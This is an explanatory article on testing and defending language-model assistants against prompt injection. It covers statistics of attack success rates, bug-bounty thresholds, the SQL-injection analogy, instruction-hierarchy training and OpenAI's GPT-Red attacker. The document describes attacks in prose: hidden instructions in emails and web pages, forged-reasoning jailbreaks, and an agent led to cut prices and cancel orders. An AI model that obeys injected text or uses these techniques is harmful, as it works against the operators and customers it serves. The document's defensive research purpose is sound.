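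In their own control, however, the fall disappeared completely when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts and not from the attacked model. The result is a strong argument for running judges at temperature zero and reporting the setting, but much weaker evidence of whether the attacks are dependable.

The right standard depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who can repeatedly ask a chatbot the same thing needs only one success, so a single-attempt attack success rate (ASR) understates the danger. If the attacker must get an agent through ten separate steps, the chance of success is closer to p^10, where p is the chance of success at each step. The defender usually has the harder task. An assistant that handles each false claim correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of handling 100 of them without a mistake.

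### What a passed test shows

When a model samples its output, a passed test shows only how it responded once. If an attack works with probability p on each run, n test runs will all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 20 test runs all miss it | Clean runs needed to rule it out at 95% confidence | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
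| 50% | about 1 in a million | 5 | nearly 100% |
| 8% | 19% | 36 | 99.98% |
| 1% | 82% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 | 10% |

As a rule of thumb, if an attack fails in all n test runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3/n. A retailer that tests a false claim 20 times and sees 20 refusals can say only that the claim works less than about 14% of the time (the rule of thumb gives 15%, which is slightly too high because there are so few runs).

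Even that covers only the wording and system the retailer tested. Kadadekar recommends testing the exact model, batch setting and kernels that will serve real users. Nguyen and colleagues similarly advise against relying on deterministic tests alone when the product will sample its outputs.

Testers with a limited budget must also choose between trying more requests and making more attempts at each. In simulations with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Conventional test suites already favour variety over repetition, and this result suggests that they need only moderately more repetition.

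### Reproducing a reported flaw

An engineer who follows the steps in a report of a problem with a model may not be able to reproduce the problem, even at temperature zero. Monteuuis and colleagues tested a commercial API by running 20 harmless prompts ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6's outputs matched exactly only 58.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

A report therefore has to include the attack's success rate and the conditions under which the reporter measured it. tianpan.co's blog post *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) proposes that reporters supply the prompt, the model version, the temperature and other settings, the success rate over at least 20 attempts, and a transcript of one full success. This is a sensible minimum, but outside reporters usually can't supply the batch state or the serving software version, because only the operator knows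 them.

Companies that pay for reports of safety problems have begun to require that attacks succeed at a minimum rate. OpenAI opened a bounty programme for such problems in March 2026. It covers prompt injection, in which a model obeys untrusted text in its prompt as an instruction. OpenAI (2026) requires that the attack hijack the victim's agent at least 50% of the time. The programme excludes general jailbreaks, although the company runs private campaigns on some of them. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* adds that people reporting an attack must use their own test accounts as victims.

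The 50% rule makes reports quick to check, because someone who tries a qualifying attack five times has at least a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. But the rule excludes an attack with an 8% success rate, which would take 36 tries to see with similar confidence. An attacker who hid that instruction in mail to 1,000 people, each with an agent that reads their inbox, would expect about 80 successes. tianpan.co gives a larger figure, 80,000 unauthorised transfers a day from an agent that makes a million tool calls, but that calculation assumes that every call carries the attack. A threshold is a reasonable way to ration reviewers' time, provided that nobody treats it as the line between safe and unsafe.

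OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry safety questions from a clean chat. This criterion measures how widely a jailbreak applies. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of success on each question would succeed on all ten in only 11% of runs, so a strong attack might need several tries to qualify.

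The system also has to stay unchanged while people test it. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, advises its customers to freeze non-critical updates during the bounty period and to announce any emergency patch. But an integrator can freeze only its own instructions and code, not the provider's model.

Many companies are not yet debating thresholds. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies on AI flaws, 71% put prompt injection in scope, compared with 27% for jailbreaks.

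### Verifying a fix and scoring severity

Testers usually confirm a repair by running the old exploit again and checking that it fails. Suppose a reworded refund claim works 8% of the time, and the retailer changes the assistant's instructions to stop it. Even if the change did nothing, there would be a 19% chance that the claim failed in all 20 new runs. The retailer needs 36 runs without a success to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at all, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1%.

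A partial fix may also be worth less than it seems. Cutting an attack's success rate from 8% to 1% reduces the expected damage from a single attempt by seven-eighths, but an attacker who can try 100 times still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The retailer should also test other wordings of the same claim, because a change to the instructions may stop only the reported wording. It has to rerun these tests whenever the provider moves to a new snapshot. If the retailer instead puts the rule into its payment code, for instance by refusing any refund on an order with a confirmed delivery, an ordinary test of that code is enough.

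A single success rate is also not enough to measure severity. 0DIN, which pays researchers for flaws in language models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 using factors such as how many models they break and how easily they adapt to new subjects. Those factors are useful to a provider or a buyer comparing models. An integrator also needs to know how many attempts an attacker can make before anyone notices and how much damage each success does.

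Whether a low attack success rate is acceptable depends on the type of harm. If fraudsters send 1,000 false claims for £40 each and 1% succeed, the retailer loses about £400, which it may decide to accept as it accepts some shoplifting. A low rate offers much less protection when a single success causes the full loss. If a message had a 1% chance of getting the assistant to leak the whole customer list, 1,000 attempts would make the leak almost certain.

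For the second type of harm, Feng and colleagues propose measuring the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen ASR. For the letter-scrambling attack on Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated from 200 attempts per request that reaching 95% would take 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. A retailer could compare such a number with its limit on messages per account.

### Whether cryptography is a fair comparison

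Someone might argue that engineers should accept a model that fails one time in a hundred, because security has always involved some chance of failure. Engineers already accept the odds that a burglar will guess the combination of a safe or that an attacker will guess an encryption key.

A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second for ten billion years would have roughly a one in a billion chance of finding it, as long as the cipher has no weakness that beats guessing. By contrast, if each attempt to attack a language model has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts.

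Better models might eventually close the gap in size between these odds, but the odds also differ in whether anyone can calculate them. The defender of a key or password can calculate the odds of a correct guess, and each added bit halves them. No one can calculate the chance that a model will obey a given message, so testers estimate it from samples. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values describe one set of requests under one attack and may change with either.

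An attacker can also greatly improve the odds against a model by choosing a message's wording carefully, because the probability of success, p, depends on the wording. Clever guessing gives no such advantage against a truly random key.

The Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to check whether a large number is prime, provides an example of a usable guarantee. Each round makes a random choice and wrongly passes a non-prime number at most one time in four. This limit holds for every non-prime number, including one an attacker has picked. After 64 independent rounds, the chance of a mistake is at most 1 in 4⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

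Repetition helps the defender here. An integrator could try to copy this by asking a model 64 times whether a refund claim is genuine and taking the majority answer. That would help with claims the model usually judges correctly, but for a message it misjudges 60% of the time, the majority would be wrong more often than a single answer. The method needs a limit on p that holds for every possible message, and nobody has one for a language model. Adding different checks to the model raises a similar problem, since their failure rates multiply only if the failures are independent.

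### Whether deterministic serving would help

Deterministic serving would remove the variation that makes testing so hard, which would make some jobs easier. One run would be enough to show how the system responds to one exact prompt. Someone reporting a problem and an engineer checking it would see the same result if they used the same prompt, settings and software. An investigator could replay the messages that led to a wrong refund and get the same tool call.

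Deterministic output would stop attackers from gaining anything by repeating a question. Nguyen and colleagues got no harmful answers when they asked Llama 2 each of 50 questions once. On a deterministic server, asking each question 100 times would have produced the same 50 refusals every time.

An attacker can still reword or scramble the message until one version works, and that version then keeps working. A message that would have worked 10% of the time under sampling might now succeed whenever the same prompt recurs. The attacker could search quietly from their own account or on their own copy of an open model, and would then need only one attempt against the victim. Feng and colleagues measured their scrambling attack at temperature 1, so their figures combine the effects of new wording and sampling.

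In practice, prompts seldom recur exactly. The retailer's prompt includes the order record, which differs between customers, so an attack that works on one order may fail on another. If the retailer adds a sentence to its instructions, every prompt changes, and a recorded attack may stop working by accident while close variants still succeed. On a deterministic server, the recorded attack would then fail in every rerun, and the people making repairs could mistake this for proof of a fix.

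With seeded sampling, the server could draw a new secret seed for every request and log it. An attacker would still face varying answers, but an investigator with the log could reproduce any of them. Reproducing an answer also requires batch-invariant kernels and a copy of the model and serving software from the time of the incident. A retailer that rents its model would have to persuade the provider to keep all of this.

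Logging random seeds would restore much of the ability to reproduce attacks and investigate incidents. It would help less with testing, because there are so many possible prompts. A 20-token message can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Ordinary programs also accept more inputs than anyone could try, but engineers can read the code to see which inputs the program will handle in the same way as the one they tested. They can't yet read a model's weights this way, so a test of one message is weak evidence of how the model will handle another, even if the result is repeatable.

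## How instructions and data come to share one channel

Even if the server always gave the same output for the same input, a customer's message could make the retailer's assistant do things the retailer never intended, because the model receives the message and the retailer's instructions as one text. Databases had a very similar problem, which developers know how to fix, but the fix doesn't work for prompts. Following the same customer's text through a database query and then a prompt shows why.

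### A database query and a prompt

Suppose a form on the retailer's website looks up delivery dates by surname. The simplest code pastes whatever the customer types into a command written in SQL, the standard language for database queries:

`SELECT delivery_date FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Shah'`

The quotation marks mark where the name starts and ends. A customer called O'Brien breaks this query by accident. The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name, parses the remaining letters as SQL, and returns an error. An attacker can end the name early on purpose by typing a quotation mark followed by valid SQL, such as a condition that is true for every row, which makes the database return everybody's orders.

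One possible defence is escaping, which means marking each special character so that the database reads it as ordinary text. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, strongly discourages relying on this. The details differ between databases, and nobody can guarantee that escaping will stop every injection. OWASP recommends a parameterised query (also called a prepared statement), in which a placeholder stands where the name will go:

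`SELECT delivery_date FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The open-source database PostgreSQL handles such a query in three steps, which PostgreSQL's *Overview* of its message protocol describes:

1. It parses the SQL text and works out what the command means.
2. It binds the customer's text to the placeholder.
3. It executes the completed query.

When "O'Brien" arrives in the second step, the engine has already established that the query reads one column of one table for one surname. It can only compare the customer's text with the surnames in that table. If an attacker types SQL, the engine searches for a customer whose surname is that text and finds none.

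This guarantee is strong but narrow. A placeholder can't stand for a table name, a column name or a sort order, so OWASP advises developers to have their code pick those from a fixed list. A placeholder also doesn't stop anyone from typing a stranger's surname and getting the stranger's delivery date, since the query is working as designed.

When the retailer's software pastes the customer's text into a prompt, it starts with a list of messages, each labelled with a role that shows who wrote it. The template then joins the messages into one sequence and inserts tags to mark the roles. In the format OpenAI published for its open gpt-oss models, a system message begins with a special start token, the ordinary word "system" and another special token, followed by the text.

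Careful software can stop a customer from forging these tags. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a front end that removes reserved markers from outside text before adding it to the prompt, similar to escaping in SQL. This protects the genuine tags, but an attacker can still type something that looks similar, and the ordinary words of the message pass through unchanged.

Next, the model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a conventional model has only one embedding per token. The embedding therefore doesn't include the word's role, and "refund" starts out as the same numbers whether it comes from the retailer's rules or from the customer's complaint.

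Some information about the role remains because the tags are still in the sequence. Each layer of the model updates a token's numbers using the tokens before it, and training teaches the model to use this context to infer which passage came from the customer. But the tags influence the result along with every other token in the prompt, and nothing limits what the text after a "user" tag can affect. Finally, the model scores the possible next tokens using the whole sequence. If the customer's wording makes a call to the refund function the most likely continuation, the model will probably produce one.

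| | Parameterised query | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's part | SQL with a placeholder | Instructions in English |
| What the system settles before it reads the customer's text | The operation, the table and the columns | Nothing |
| Where the customer's text goes | Into one slot | Into the same sequence as the instructions |
| Effect of text that looks like a command | None, since the engine treats it as a surname | Depends on the model, the wording and the rest of the prompt |

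Model servers often process a fixed set of instructions once and reuse the stored result for later prompts. This only saves time. Unlike parsing a command first, it doesn't commit the model to any action, and the customer's text still affects every token of the reply.

### Earlier cases and their repairs

Telephone engineers had this problem before database programmers did. In the 1960s, AT&T's network carried control signals on the same path as callers' voices, and a 2,600 Hz tone signalled to the switch that a caller had hung up. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (May 2024) describes how John Draper noticed that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the same tone, which let people call from pay phones without paying. AT&T changed some tones, made others more complicated and tried to keep them secret, but callers could in principle imitate any signal that travelled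 with the voice. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, provided a lasting fix by putting control signals on a separate channel, so that whistling into the phone no longer had any effect.

Computer memory has a similar weakness because it stores both programs and data as bits. In a buffer overflow, a program copies outside data into a space that is too small, and the excess overwrites the memory next to it. That memory may include the address from which the processor will take its next instruction, so an attacker can change the address and make the processor run the data they just sent as instructions.

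CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's computer emergency response team, describes earlier attempts to stop computers from running data as instructions. The PDP-11/45, an early minicomputer, already distinguished instruction space from data space, and modern processors have the no-execute bit. Attackers then developed return-oriented programming, in which they supply only a list of addresses and the processor runs the fragments of the program's own code at those addresses, in that order. CERT.at considers memory-safe languages the best remedy because they don't rely on the programmer to check the size of every write.

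Cross-site scripting works because web pages mix text and markup in a single string. If a results page repeats a search term exactly and the term contains a script in script tags, the browser runs it. The usual fix is to escape the angle brackets so that the browser displays them. Modern web frameworks do this automatically.

This last repair leaves text and markup in one channel, so sharing a channel isn't always unsafe. Escaping works on web pages because HTML has a formal grammar that lets software find every character that might begin a tag. English has no such grammar. Almost any English text can be an instruction to a language model, as CERT.at points out, and it isn't clear that anyone has formally defined how quotation should work for these models. Prompts therefore have neither a separate channel for commands nor a grammar that would make a shared channel safe.

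### The origin of prompt injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence but followed an instruction inside it instead. The attack still worked when the prompt warned the model about such tricks. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2022), proposed the name "prompt injection" and compared the attack to SQL injection. Willison wanted an API that would accept instructions and data as separate parameters, but a reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already did, and that instructions in its data parameter could still override the intended ones.

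Four days after the first post, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat cross-site scripting and SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

In March 2023, OpenAI changed its interface so that developers using the new ChatGPT models sent a list of messages instead of a single block of text. The list looked much like the separate parameters Willison had wanted, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* explained that the model still received the input as a sequence of tokens. In April, Willison added a note to the original post saying that parameterised prompts now seemed extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing architecture.

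In Goodside's examples, the attacker typed directly into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) showed that attackers don't need access to the application. They can put instructions where the model is likely to retrieve them, a method the paper named indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser, and hidden text on that page influenced its answers. The paper also demonstrated the attack on code-completion tools and on test applications built with GPT-4. It compared reading untrusted text with running arbitrary code, and warned that an assistant able to read and send email could spread malicious instructions from one inbox to another.

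This means that people other than the retailer's customers could also attack the system. If the order record includes a note from the courier, anyone who can write that note can put text into the prompt.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, doesn't solve prompt injection. Chen and colleagues point out that the injected request may be harmless in itself. Issuing a £40 refund is normal for the retailer's assistant and is wrong only when the retailer's rules don't allow it.

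### Where the SQL comparison misleads

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C warns that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a complete fix exists. He had noticed many security professionals with web application experience making this mistake.

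A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. A parameterised query enforces this distinction, which the engine already makes. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Detecting attacks, marking passages as data and training models to prioritise instructions are all attempts to add the distinction from outside. David C concludes from this that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

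David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only make confusion less likely and less harmful, so the NCSC's design advice concentrates on limiting what a confused model can do. Without such limits, the history of SQL injection could repeat itself. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few were protected. Safe defaults became common only after a decade of breaches.

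The account of how current models work is convincing. The prediction is less certain, and "may never" is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows, because the lack of a built-in distinction today doesn't prove that nobody can build one. Zverev and colleagues, for instance, apply a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that arrives as data. "Refund" in a customer's message then starts out as different numbers from "refund" in the retailer's rules, even though the model still only predicts the next token. The rotation restores the missing label, but the model must still learn in training to treat labelled tokens as data, and whether training can make that dependable is a separate problem. Schneier on Security expects a researcher to separate the two paths someday.

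Chen and colleagues take the opposite view, calling prompt injection another case of the old pattern and proposing the old remedy, an interface with separate inputs for the prompt and the data. But they add that this interface is useful only with a model trained to treat the two inputs differently. In practice the two views differ little. The SQL comparison is right about the cause of prompt injection, but it is a poor guide to how completely the problem can be fixed.

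### Why agents need instructions from data

Strictly separating instructions from data would also reduce an agent's usefulness more than a database's. People often want an agent to change its plans because of something it has read, whereas nobody wants a surname to change a database query.

Researchers commonly define separation to mean that a model follows no instruction in text tagged as data. Christodorescu and colleagues think this may be too restrictive. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. The user didn't ask for the second summary but would probably be glad to have it.

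Agents also learn how to use a tool from its description, which usually comes from the tool's maker. A coding agent reads a project's notes to learn how to build and test the software. Anthropic's Skills and the add-ons for OpenClaw, another agent, are packages of outside instructions that users install deliberately. An agent that ignored all such text would be safer, but its user would have to spell out every step in advance.

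Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a welcome change of plan from an attack by where the triggering text came from and how much it changes the plan. Suppose the retailer's assistant reads, "This customer is owed a full refund." If an employee wrote that in the order record, the assistant should act on it. If the customer wrote it in an email, the assistant should check the claim against the rules. A filter that looks only at the words could not tell these cases apart, because the words are identical. The size of the change matters too. The assistant can probably follow a note that refers it to a linked order, but it should not follow an instruction to mail out the customer list, even one that appears to come from an employee.

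### What browsers have and agents lack

Christodorescu and colleagues list several mechanisms that browsers use to contain untrusted scripts. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent of each for an agent.

| Browser mechanism | What it does | What an agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Content Security Policy | Determines which outside scripts a page may load | A list of sources whose instructions the agent may follow |
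| Same-origin policy | Restricts the page data that a script from elsewhere can read | A limit on the private data that one source's text can reach |
| Frame sandboxing | Isolates outside content from the rest of the page | A separate place to process outside text, with few tools or none |
| Subresource Integrity | Checks that a script hasn't changed since the developer approved it | A check that a tool description hasn't changed since approval |

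Ordinary code can easily compare a tool description with an approved version before the model sees it. A list of trusted sources is harder to enforce. The integrator's code usually has a record of where it fetched each passage, but once the passages are combined in the prompt, the model's tool calls come with no reliable record of which passage led to them.

A web address is also less useful to an agent than to a browser for deciding what to trust. A browser can mostly judge a script by the site it came from, because the site's owner chooses which scripts to include and the site's software escapes whatever visitors post. An agent reading the same page may follow an instruction in any visitor's comment, so it needs to know who wrote the instruction.

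The owner's role has no good equivalent either. A web page has someone who decides what code belongs on it. An agent often starts from a vague request, and its user expects it to find the remaining instructions along the way. Christodorescu and colleagues say that agents have either no sandboxing or a probabilistic substitute, such as training the model to rank some sources above others.

Software makers can sometimes restrict a risky feature. Android discourages apps from loading new code while they run. Microsoft took years to bring macros (small programs inside office documents) under control, as CERT.at recalls, but it now disables them by default, and a .docx file cannot contain any. No comparable file type can keep instructions out of English prose. Any document an agent can read might contain an instruction, and so might an image or a recording if the model accepts those.

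A model that never obeyed instructions in its data could still be manipulated. Christodorescu and colleagues describe tool descriptions that include misleading examples of how to call the tool. An agent can copy harmful values from such an example without following any command. The attack resembles return-oriented programming, which also gets around a ban on executing data by supplying only data. Christodorescu and colleagues expect that separating instructions from data would prevent a large share of prompt injections but probably not all, since a model that acts on data must be influenced by it.

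The value in a parameterised query also affects the result, but only by determining which rows match. The retailer's assistant has to rely partly on what the customer writes when deciding whether to pay a refund. A customer who falsely reports that a kettle never arrived may therefore get the £40 refund without giving the assistant any instruction.

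## Whether training can teach a model the boundary

The retailer's instructions and the customer's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The interface doesn't force the model to treat them differently, but a provider can train it to. Such training began in 2024, and some attacks that succeeded almost every time against models from 2025 now mostly fail. It is less clear whether the models have learned to tell where text comes from or only what attacks tend to look like. This matters to the retailer because an attacker can write something that doesn't resemble past attacks.

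### Ranking the roles

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to rank text by its role. In OpenAI's version, system messages, which hold the provider's rules, rank highest, followed by the integrator's developer messages, the user's messages, and the results of tool calls. The model should follow all compatible instructions and, when two conflict, follow the higher-ranked one. Text in a tool result has no authority of its own, so the model should treat it as information, not instructions.

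In 2024, OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split one request into parts and put the parts at different levels of priority. A request for a short apology in Spanish, for example, could become a developer message asking for Spanish and a user message asking for a short apology. The correct output was the answer to the original request. For conflicting instructions, another model wrote attacks, and the correct output was what the model would have written without seeing the lower-ranked instruction.

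Under these rules, the retailer's assistant should reply in French if a customer asks it to, because the refund rules don't mention language. If a customer adds that the retailer has suspended its refund rules, the assistant should give the same answer it would have given without that sentence.

The compatible examples matter because a model could otherwise score well by ignoring everything a user asks. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and earns a reward for good ones, has the same weakness. If the reward depends only on resisting attacks, a model that refuses every request earns full marks. OpenAI therefore checked for needless refusals as well when it trained GPT-5 Mini on a set of role conflicts called IH-Challenge. Higher scores are better in every row:

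| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user message | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer message against user message | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System message against developer message | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Avoiding needless refusals (IH-Challenge) | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Preference score in ordinary chat | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Failures in the second row, the one that concerns the retailer, fell from 17% to 5%. Results on conflicts between system and developer messages didn't improve, so a model doesn't necessarily learn the whole ranking at once. In the chat results, the preference score fell, and the model's win rate against an older model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, although OpenAI lists these results under the heading "No capability regressions".

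### Attackers who adapt

A defence can do well on a fixed set of attacks without being much harder to break. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored an attack to each defence. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and revised the text. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

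Two of the 12 defences were models trained specifically against prompt injection. In a test of agents, Meta SecAlign let through 2% of the fixed attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. StruQ, the design by Chen and colleagues with separate inputs for prompt and data, failed in every case the team tried, mostly to attacks that imitated system-level text inside the data. Defences that only added wording to the prompt let through about 1% of the fixed attacks but over 95% of the adapted ones. Separate detector models did little better, with adapted attacks beating three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

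The test conditions favored the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, in the tests of detectors, could see the detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues defend this as normal practice in security, where defenders assume that the attacker knows the design. They attribute the trained models' failure to training on attacks prepared in advance, an approach that had failed years earlier for image classifiers. Training helped those classifiers when developers kept adapting the attacks to the model as it improved, but it protected only against the kinds of attack they searched for during training.

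OpenAI has since built such a loop. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that trains alongside a group of defending models. Each practice scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defenders earn one for both resisting the attack and finishing their original task, which discourages them from refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

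The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of a public injection contest, compared with 13% for human testers. A year earlier, by contrast, Nasr and colleagues had found that people collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected set, while automated search succeeded in only 69%. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. A dishonest customer would want much the same from the retailer's assistant.

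OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in summer 2026. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that puts fake reasoning into the prompt, written to look like the target model's own. This attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family.

### Current figures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the company's strongest model of September 2026 on two tests of indirect injection. The first uses OpenAI's own automated attacks, and OpenAI reports the share of queries on which the model resisted. The second comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. In that test, the model fails a scenario if any of 15 attempts succeeds. The Decoder reports results on Gray Swan's test for two of Anthropic's models. The table shows all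 these results as attack success rates.

| Model | OpenAI's own attacks, per query | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% |

Each company's newer model is clearly better than its older one. Comparisons between the two companies are less reliable, because Gray Swan's benchmark draws on successive rounds of a contest and the companies may have used different selections of attacks. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of this type.

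OpenAI's attacks come from GPT-Red, which also generates attacks for training, so these scores partly measure how well the model learned to resist the kind of attacks it was trained on. Gray Swan's attacks are a more independent check, and they seem to be harder. If Astra had a 0.21% chance of failing on each attempt, independent of the others, it would fail in about 3% of scenarios within 15 attempts, but it failed in 8.5%.

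The frequently quoted score of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, has a less certain origin. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had released the result on 7 October, but took the figure from a blog's analysis of the system card. The original source is probably an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that OpenAI added to the Astra card on 22 September. OpenAI plotted the indirect-injection results there and wrote only that both models had improved substantially on their predecessors. The test, which Astra also took, uses malicious instructions in third-party content to try to redirect an agent, so a score of 97.13% means that about 2.9% of attack queries succeeded.

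That number calls for some caution. Cross gives GPT-6 Luna a score of 95.80%, or a failure rate of 4.2%, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the older GPT-5.6 Luna a failure rate of 2.94%. That would make the new model worse, contrary to OpenAI's description. OpenAI may have rerun the older model on a harder version of the test, or the blog may have misread the plot. If the figure for GPT-6 Sol is right, a retailer that chose Sol over Astra to save money would face about 14 times as many successful injections from the same attacks.

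OpenAI also tested dots, its always-on agents based on Astra, in a setting much like the retailer's mailbox. In each of 100 trials, an agent received 500 emails, including 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red refined its emails using feedback from earlier attempts, and none of its 2,638 attempts worked. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three implies that the success rate of such refined emails is probably below about 0.1%. But attempts in the same chain build on one another, and all came from one attacker. Human testers initially found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures. OpenAI then changed its policy on when an agent should ask its user for confirmation, so the final result depends on that policy as well as the model's training.

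The same model can also perform very differently from one test to another. In a challenge Willison describes, 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a coding environment, the rate was zero. The attackers, tasks and instructions all differed, so it isn't clear which factor mattered most, but an integrator can't apply a score from one kind of agent to another.

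### What a model uses to tell roles apart

A model could resist an injection because it has identified the text as coming from a web page, or because the text resembles attacks in its training data. Success rates can't distinguish these explanations. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to distinguish them with role probes. These are simple classifiers that use a token's hidden state, the model's internal numbers for that token, to estimate which role the model has assigned to it.

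If such a probe were trained on ordinary conversations, it might learn to recognise the style of user messages instead of their tags, because the two occur together. Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking passages of web text that weren't instructions and wrapping each one in five different tags, for system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could tell them apart only by the effect of the tag. For each model, they used 1,250 passages and trained a linear probe at every layer. The probe gives each token a probability for each role, and the probability for "user", for instance, is the token's "Userness".

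The researchers then tested the probes on text whose style did not match its tags. In a short conversation about gardening, passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, those passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. A larger test used 200 real conversations and four open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. User messages relabelled as tool results still scored 76% to 88% as user text, and at most 20% as tool text.

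Text also scored lower as system text the later it came in the prompt, and adding more system tags made no difference. This may explain an earlier finding that long system prompts lose priority. It also suggests that the retailer should be wary of putting an important refund rule at the end of several pages of instructions.

To test whether this confusion helps attackers, Ye and colleagues hid a command to send out a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They framed the same command with 212 different templates, some of which claimed that the text came from the user, and grouped 1,000 attempts by the command's Userness. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Only 24% of the templates claimed that the text came from the user, but those templates accounted for all of the top 5% by Userness.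 Higher Userness also predicted more success among the templates that made this claim, so the measurement reflects more than the claim itself.

An experiment with forged reasoning gives more direct evidence that style causes the failures. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini, and the nano, mini and full versions of GPT-5. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. With forged reasoning added, success exceeded 80% on the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 models. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). But when another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the characteristic style, average success fell from 61% to 10%.

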